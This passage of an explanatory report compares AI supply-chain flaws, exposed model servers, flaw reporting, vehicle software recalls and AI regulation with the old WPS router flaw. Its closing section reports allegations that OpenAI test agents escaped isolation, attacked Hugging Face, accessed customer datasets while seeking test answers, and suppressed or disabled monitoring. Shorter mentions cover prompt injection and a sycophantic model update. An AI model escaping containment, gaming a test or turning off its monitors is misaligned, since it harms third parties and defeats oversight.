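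Pickle is convenient because it can save almost anything, and it poses little risk to people who open only their own files. It became a serious problem as people began to exchange models through public sites. Like the WPS PIN, it was a convenient design that many products adopted.

In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a safer file format that holds a model's weights but no instructions to run. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that the first repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) adopted it within six days. Hugging Face also built a tool that converted existing models automatically, and the tool accounted for 95.7% of adoptions. Router makers had nothing comparable, because no central site held the firmware that people were using.

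But 98.7% of the repositories that used the tool kept the old file next to the new one. Publishers had a good reason, since older software might not be able to read safetensors, but any program that requests the old file still gets it. The Wi-Fi Alliance made a similar compromise when it kept the PIN so that existing printers and laptops would go on working.

### Changing the default

The software that opens the file can also provide protection. In late 2022, PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models, added a loading mode that runs only functions on a short approved list. For more than two years developers had to turn this mode on themselves, so it didn't protect the many who had never heard of the danger. PyTorch made it the default with version 2.6 in January 2025 (Kellas and colleagues give November 2024).

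The new default did not protect everyone, because some harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15%) had at least one model that the restricted mode would refuse to open. Some makers of other software, including the developers of the text-analysis library flair, turned the mode off to keep their products working. People who load a model through flair get the old, unsafe behaviour without choosing it and perhaps without knowing.

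The restricted mode also had a flaw. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers announced that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with the mode on. Version 2.6 fixed this. Users who had followed the advice and turned the mode on in an older version were still exposed, much like the owner of a Linksys WRT54G2 who had set WPS to off. These PyTorch users had to learn of the announcement and upgrade.

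### How common is pickle now?

Three studies of Hugging Face give very different figures for the use of unsafe model formats. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that 59% of model files used formats it classed as unsafe. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 9.3%, but looked only at repositories created in the year to June 2026.

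| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* | 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories | 59% not in safetensors |
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% contained pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 new repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% contained pickle |

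The three studies counted different things, so their figures don't show a fall from 59% to 9% in two years. The first counted files, and its unsafe group included several formats besides pickle. The other two counted repositories, but Kellas and colleagues included old ones.

The last two figures correspond roughly to different dates in the WPS response. The 9.3% describes what publishers are releasing now, so it relates to the third date, when new units ship without the flawed feature. The 44.9% describes the installed base, which matters for the fourth date. Most new models evidently don't use pickle, but many older ones still do. Kellas and colleagues found that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle files were still rising in early 2025 and had reached 2.1 billion. Most of these downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so the total doesn't show how often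 anyone opened a pickle file.

Very few pickle files are malicious. Hugging Face's scanner had checked 8,859 of those that Qin and colleagues identified, and marked only 21 as unsafe. It marked another 2,998 with "caution", which leaves the user to decide. That is difficult because the scanner also raises false alarms. In a separate test, it flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or one in four. Users who keep seeing warnings about harmless files may well start to ignore the warnings.

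### Warnings that developers do not see

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged for pickle and other problems. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 software projects. The recurring code patterns they analysed showed no sign that developers verified where a model had come from or made it safe before loading it. Some developers had explicitly allowed the model to run its own code.

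One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects and 82 public web applications, and other people had derived 24 models from it. Only four of the 24 had moved to the safetensors file format, and the others kept the older one. Most of them had not been scanned. The warning stayed on the original model's page, where someone using a derived model had no reason to look.

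The counts somewhat overstate the danger. A model's name in a project's code doesn't prove that anyone still runs the project, and the name that appeared most often belonged to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A flag can also be wrong. But the researchers could search only public code, so they missed whatever companies use privately.

### Servers that anyone can reach

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Other software can send it requests, and it has no built-in login. When installed directly, it accepts requests only from the same computer by default. But its official package for Docker, a popular system for installing server software, also accepts requests from other machines, and tutorials often tell users to allow such requests. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet may then be able to use it.

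In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for such servers every day for a year. They found 10,473 addresses on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026, an increase of 53%. Many addresses appeared in only some of the scans, so the total for the year was much higher, at 152,137.

The researchers also recorded which version of Ollama each server was running, to track the response to five security flaws. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.9% of the addresses that lacked the fix at the start had it by the end of the year, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. The rest, at least about a third for each flaw, were still online without the fix.

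If someone upgraded a server and moved it to a new address at the same time, the server would count as having disappeared, so the true upgrade rate was probably higher. An old version number also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw on that server.

The share of servers without a repair could fall quickly even though hardly anyone upgraded. For the most recent of the five flaws, it fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because new servers ran newer software. For the oldest, which Ollama had repaired in 2024, the share rose from 7.9% to 9.3% as more servers appeared with a version from before the repair. Similarly, if a later survey had found fewer routers with WPS on, the reason might have been that owners had bought new routers, without anyone repairing the old ones.

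Ten hosting companies accounted for 47% of the exposed servers, weighted by how long each stayed online. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that these companies warn their customers and change the defaults in their installation packages. Hosting companies had a similar reach in the response to Heartbleed.

Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers, shows what can happen when a maker disputes a flaw. Its interface let anyone who could reach it run programs on those computers without logging in. When security researchers reported this in 2023, Ray's maker, Anyscale, disputed that it was a vulnerability, saying that it had designed Ray for use inside a protected network and that whoever ran it was responsible for keeping strangers out. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were breaking into exposed Ray servers. Anyscale then released a tool that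 let users check whether their servers were exposed.

According to Oligo, the number of Ray servers reachable from the internet grew from a few thousand at the time of that first investigation to more than 230,000 in November 2025. The two counts may not have used the same method, and some of the growth must reflect Ray's popularity. Anyscale's position was reasonable for an expert who had read the documentation. But it relied on others to take a precaution, as the Wi-Fi Alliance had done when it only recommended a lockout.

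### An example that people copied

Developers also copy code that its author never meant as a finished product. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and published small example programs to show how it worked. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that one of these programs, which connected a model to a database, didn't properly separate ordinary text from database commands, a well-known kind of mistake.

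Anthropic had archived the program a few weeks earlier, so people could still read it online, but it would get no more changes. By then developers had made more than 5,000 copies. Anthropic told Trend Micro that archived code was outside the scope of its security reports and that it did not plan a fix.

This reply has some merit. The program was a demonstration, and a company that had to maintain every example forever would publish fewer of them. Repairing the original also would not have fixed existing copies unless their owners adopted the repair. But it would have protected people who copied the program later and given owners of existing copies a repair to install. Without it, every developer had to notice Trend Micro's report and write their own repair. How many of the 5,000 copies ended up in working products is unknown.

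### A toy that the model's provider can cut off

A physical product that depends on a hosted model can be easier to withdraw than a downloaded file. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of Kumma, FoloToy's talking teddy bear, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual subjects. FoloToy stopped selling it and promised a safety review. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models because the company had broken OpenAI's rules.

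Stopping sales of a toy bear protects only future buyers. Cutting off the AI model it uses can also protect children who already have one, without their parents having to read a warning or change a setting. No router maker could disable the WPS PIN this way in routers it had already sold.

But OpenAI's cut-off applied only to its own models. A toy maker can connect its toy to another company's model, and FoloToy was selling Kumma again before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing. If a toy ran an open-weight model on its own chip, no provider could cut it off. The maker would have to send out an update, if the toy could receive one, or ask parents to return the toy.

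## Who can make an AI company withdraw a feature, and how is the repair checked?

Regulators can force some AI products off the market, but their powers depend on whether the product is a car, a toy, a downloaded program or a hosted model. Checking a repair is harder, because outsiders usually can't see what the company changed in a hosted model. Until recently, they also had no standard way to report faults.

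### What a CVE number covers

Anyone who found a software flaw in 2011 could use an established reporting system. The WPS PIN flaw got a CERT note and a number, CVE-2011-5053, in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Owners and researchers could use that number to look up the same flaw across products. Many people who find flaws also set a deadline for publishing them, which seems to make companies patch sooner.

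The CVE catalogue covers the software around AI models better than it covers the models' behaviour. A flaw that makes a program run hostile code when it opens a pickle file easily qualifies for an entry. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide to which AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The guide covered unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The working group behind the guide stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, rather than in the models themselves.

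In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes models, argues that a model producing a bad answer is usually working as its training shaped it, and that the application should catch the problem. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA would give a model a CVE number only if the fault breaks one of these guarantees and is specific to that model, so that the number helps people find and fix it. The one likely exception it allows is a model that someone deliberately corrupted during training.

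NVIDIA thinks model faults almost never meet either condition, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 clearly met the second. It was one identifiable version, and OpenAI fixed the fault by restoring the previous one. Although the update was harmful, it wouldn't qualify for a CVE number, because flattering people doesn't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability.

AI companies are getting a larger role in the CVE catalogue by finding flaws in other companies' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets them assign numbers to flaws they find with their models. An AI company can issue a number after 72 hours if the supplier can't issue its own and nobody else has issued one. The pilot covers ordinary software flaws and doesn't add model behaviour to the catalogue.

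### Where reports about models go

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of harm from AI as largely ad hoc. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) set out proposals from a 2024 workshop for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and a shared system for passing reports on. Some of the same researchers then built such a system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing ways to report an AI flaw or incident (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

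AI companies' forms for reporting flaws had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Google's programme recognised four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports on only three, and sent complaints about content elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when other models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a fault in five companies' models may therefore have to fill in five different forms.

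The forms also tend to omit details a developer needs to reproduce the fault. A person can use Anthropic's Claude on its website, through the API, or inside another company's product such as Cursor, and each model comes in several versions and modes. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the version, how the user reached the model, and the user's location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Without those details, nobody can later repeat the original test to check whether a repair worked.

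FLARE-AI, the researchers' own system, has six required fields and can send one report to many recipients, including the CERT Coordination Center, which published the WPS note. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's staff will review the reports, contact every affected company where warranted, and issue CVE numbers and public notes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system speeds up repairs, and a company that receives a report through it has no new obligation to act.

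OpenAI and Anthropic pay people who report ways around their models' safeguards, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have welcomed these programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports wide differences among 264 companies in whether they acknowledge flaws specific to AI.

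### Why a changed model is hard to test

A router with a given firmware version either accepted the PIN with WPS off or refused it. A model may handle the same request well nine times and badly the tenth, so one good answer after a repair proves very little. If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The next table shows how many tests, by this formula, give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

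| How often the fault appears | Test conversations needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Even the rarest of these faults would matter on a large service. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a fault in one conversation in 10,000 would affect 50,000 people a week. An outside tester would need about 30,000 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers who write short, artificial requests could easily miss a fault that develops over weeks of intimate conversation.

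Once a company has replaced a hosted model, outsiders also often can't confirm that their test would have caught the fault, because they can run the old version only if the company still offers it as a snapshot. Ian Hayes could make this check on a Belkin router by turning WPS back on.

The method of repair also matters. Retraining the model changes its behaviour wherever people use it, but may cause new faults in unrelated tasks. An edit to the system prompt affects only products that use that prompt. A filter protects only the routes it covers. Grok's limits, for example, worked much better on its public account than in its private chatbot. Companies rarely reveal which method they used, so outsiders don't know where to look for gaps. A company's assurance can be sincere and still wrong, as Cisco's table of WPS switches was.

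Government testers sometimes get more access than ordinary users. The UK's AI Security Institute has credited its work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems partly to non-public tools and details of safeguards that the companies supplied. This access allows much better testing than a journalist can do with an ordinary account, but the companies provided it voluntarily.

### Tesla's rolling stop

The best public records of software repairs are those for cars. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles sold in the United States must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to act. A recall can consist entirely of a software update.

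In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a function it called "rolling stop" let them pass through all-way stops, where every driver has to halt, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the function worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

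Tesla introduced the function on 20 October 2020 for a small group trying its Full Self-Driving Beta software. The company met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss it, and decided on 20 January to disable the function. By then it had been in use for 457 days, but the decision came only ten days after the first meeting. Tesla described the decision as voluntary and said it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function. The timing suggests that the regulator's attention mattered a great deal, since a company in that position knows that NHTSA can order the change if the company refuses to make it.

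The rolling-stop repair was unusually easy to check. Engineers had deliberately designed the feature to work under fixed conditions, so a tester could drive an updated car to a quiet junction that met them and see whether it stopped completely. Tesla planned to start sending the update over the air in early February and to post letters to owners on 28 March. Owners had to install the update, but they didn't have to find a setting or look for a file on a website.

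### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a much harder fault to repair. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them without asking anyone, so it resembles the provider of a hosted model more closely than Tesla does.

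| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo broadly deploys the software version with the fault |
| 22 September 2025 | First known case |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to send out an urgent repair |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the repair on every affected car |
| 2 December 2025 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
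| 12 January 2026 | A repaired Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), filed by Waymo, covers 3,067 vehicles and explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to make way for buses and other priority vehicles. The August 2025 software changed how the cars predicted what others would do, and in some cases it then calculated that the car was blocking the school bus and should move. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with this behaviour. The last car was updated 56 days after the first known case.

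The recall produced a public account of the cause, the dates and the number of vehicles. It changed nothing in the cars, because Waymo had finished the repair 15 days before it decided to hold a recall. NHTSA had pressed for the recall. In an email of 24 November, the head of its defects office asked Waymo whether it had developed a repair and, if so, whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). No authority routinely asks chatbot providers those questions.

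Her email also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving while Austin's pupils travel to and from school, as the school district had requested after documenting 19 violations. Waymo refused the district's request, saying its repairs were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes NHTSA's new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

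The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months beforehand, while the period afterwards lasted nearly a year. If Waymo's cars had passed ten buses in the eight weeks before the repair and 15 in the 40 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by 70%. NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Waymo's reply is no easier to judge, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first known case.

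The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order a recall, describes the incident of 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's November repair could have worked as described and still not prevented this, because it dealt with a different cause. To catch this failure, a check would have had to cover how the cars behave near school buses as well as their code.

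Waymo handled two later faults more cautiously, limiting its service before it had a final repair. When its cars risked entering closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA. For a fault that could take cars into floodwater, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026, according to another NHTSA recall letter. Passengers lost some journeys, but their safety didn't depend on a repair that nobody had yet tested on the road.

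### Which laws can force a withdrawal

No single authority has NHTSA's role for AI in general. Several laws cover parts of the field, and more than one could apply to the same product. The table gives their status as of 5 December 2026.

| Law or case | Position | Can it force a withdrawal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US vehicle safety law | In force | Yes, NHTSA can order a recall |
| UK product security law | In force since April 2024 | Yes, for connected consumer products that break its rules |
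| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Duties began 11 September 2026 | No, it requires reports |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, security and updates | Duties begin 11 December 2027 | Yes, from that date |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers began 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | First due in August 2026, with a delay proposed | Yes, once the rules apply |
| EU product liability directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No, it provides compensation |
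| FTC inquiries | Pending | Not by themselves, but a later order could |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending | Only if the court orders it |

### Connected products in Britain and the EU

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer devices that connect to a network, including routers and talking toys. Makers may not use the same default password on every unit. They must tell people how to report a security flaw and state how long they will provide security updates. The government can stop sales of a product that breaks these rules or require a recall, and it can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

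The rules are narrow despite those penalties. A maker must publish how long it will support a product, but the law sets no minimum. The password rule exempts PINs used to pair devices over protocols outside the Internet Protocol suite, and this exemption appears to cover the WPS PIN. A talking toy that discussed sexual subjects with children could meet all three requirements, although other consumer and toy safety laws might apply. The law doesn't cover a hosted chatbot that comes without a device.

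The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers devices and software sold in the EU, along with any remote service they need to work. It generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a browser. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must also inform affected users, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, and these reporting rules don't give the authorities a new power to remove the product.

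The stronger duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for at least five years unless the product has a shorter expected life. Where automatic updates suit the product, they must be on by default. National authorities will be able to order repairs, withdrawals and recalls. A router maker that released firmware with the Pixie Dust flaw, as several did years after its disclosure, would then risk breaking the law. But these duties will mostly apply to products that reach the market after the start date, so they won't cover many of the routers now in people's homes.

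### Models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute gets such access by agreement.

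Under the EU AI Act, "withdrawal" of an AI system means keeping it from reaching new customers, while "recall" includes disabling it for those who already have it. The provider of a hosted model can do both on the same day. An order to the publisher of an open-weight model could only stop it from distributing more copies.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to make them comply. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4o, released in May 2024, from its own API more than six months before that deadline.

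For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, the Act resembles a recall law. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, and national authorities can order a withdrawal. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. They don't cover every chatbot that might harm someone, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose.

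### Liability for a missing update

The EU's revised product liability directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It explicitly treats software, including AI that runs on a provider's computers, as a product, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as injury. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Products that reached the market on or before that date stay under the old rules.

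Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update within its control. In 2012, a maker that left an old router unrepaired risked little beyond damage to its reputation. Under the new rules, if a stranger used such a router to destroy someone's data, that person might have a claim against the maker. The directive mainly protects individuals, so a business that lost money would usually have to rely on other laws.

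Courts will also be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume that a product was defective if the company doesn't comply. That may help reveal what an AI company changed, but only after someone has suffered harm and sued. A judgment for compensation makes it more expensive to leave a flawed feature in place, but doesn't oblige the company to switch it off.

### The FTC's inquiries

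In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC's inquiry into chatbots and children was already under way.

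A subpoena requires a company to supply information but not to change a product. The FTC can go further if it finds unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it for five years from using the technology for surveillance in its shops. The ban counts as a withdrawal, but it came years after the events and applied to only one company.

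### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a test.

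*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

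One of them affects how anyone can check an AI company's repairs. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about over 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, although the company had made only 27 public. Some of the gap may come from how each side defines an incident. If the figures are right, people who relied on public reports knew of at most a third of the incidents. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If its monitoring can fail this way, OpenAI itself might not have a full count.

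California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the practices it considers unlawful, pay penalties and give up any profits from them. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. The order to change its practices could affect OpenAI more than either penalty. But the suit concerns how the company develops and tests its models, and a victory for California wouldn't necessarily remove any feature from ChatGPT.
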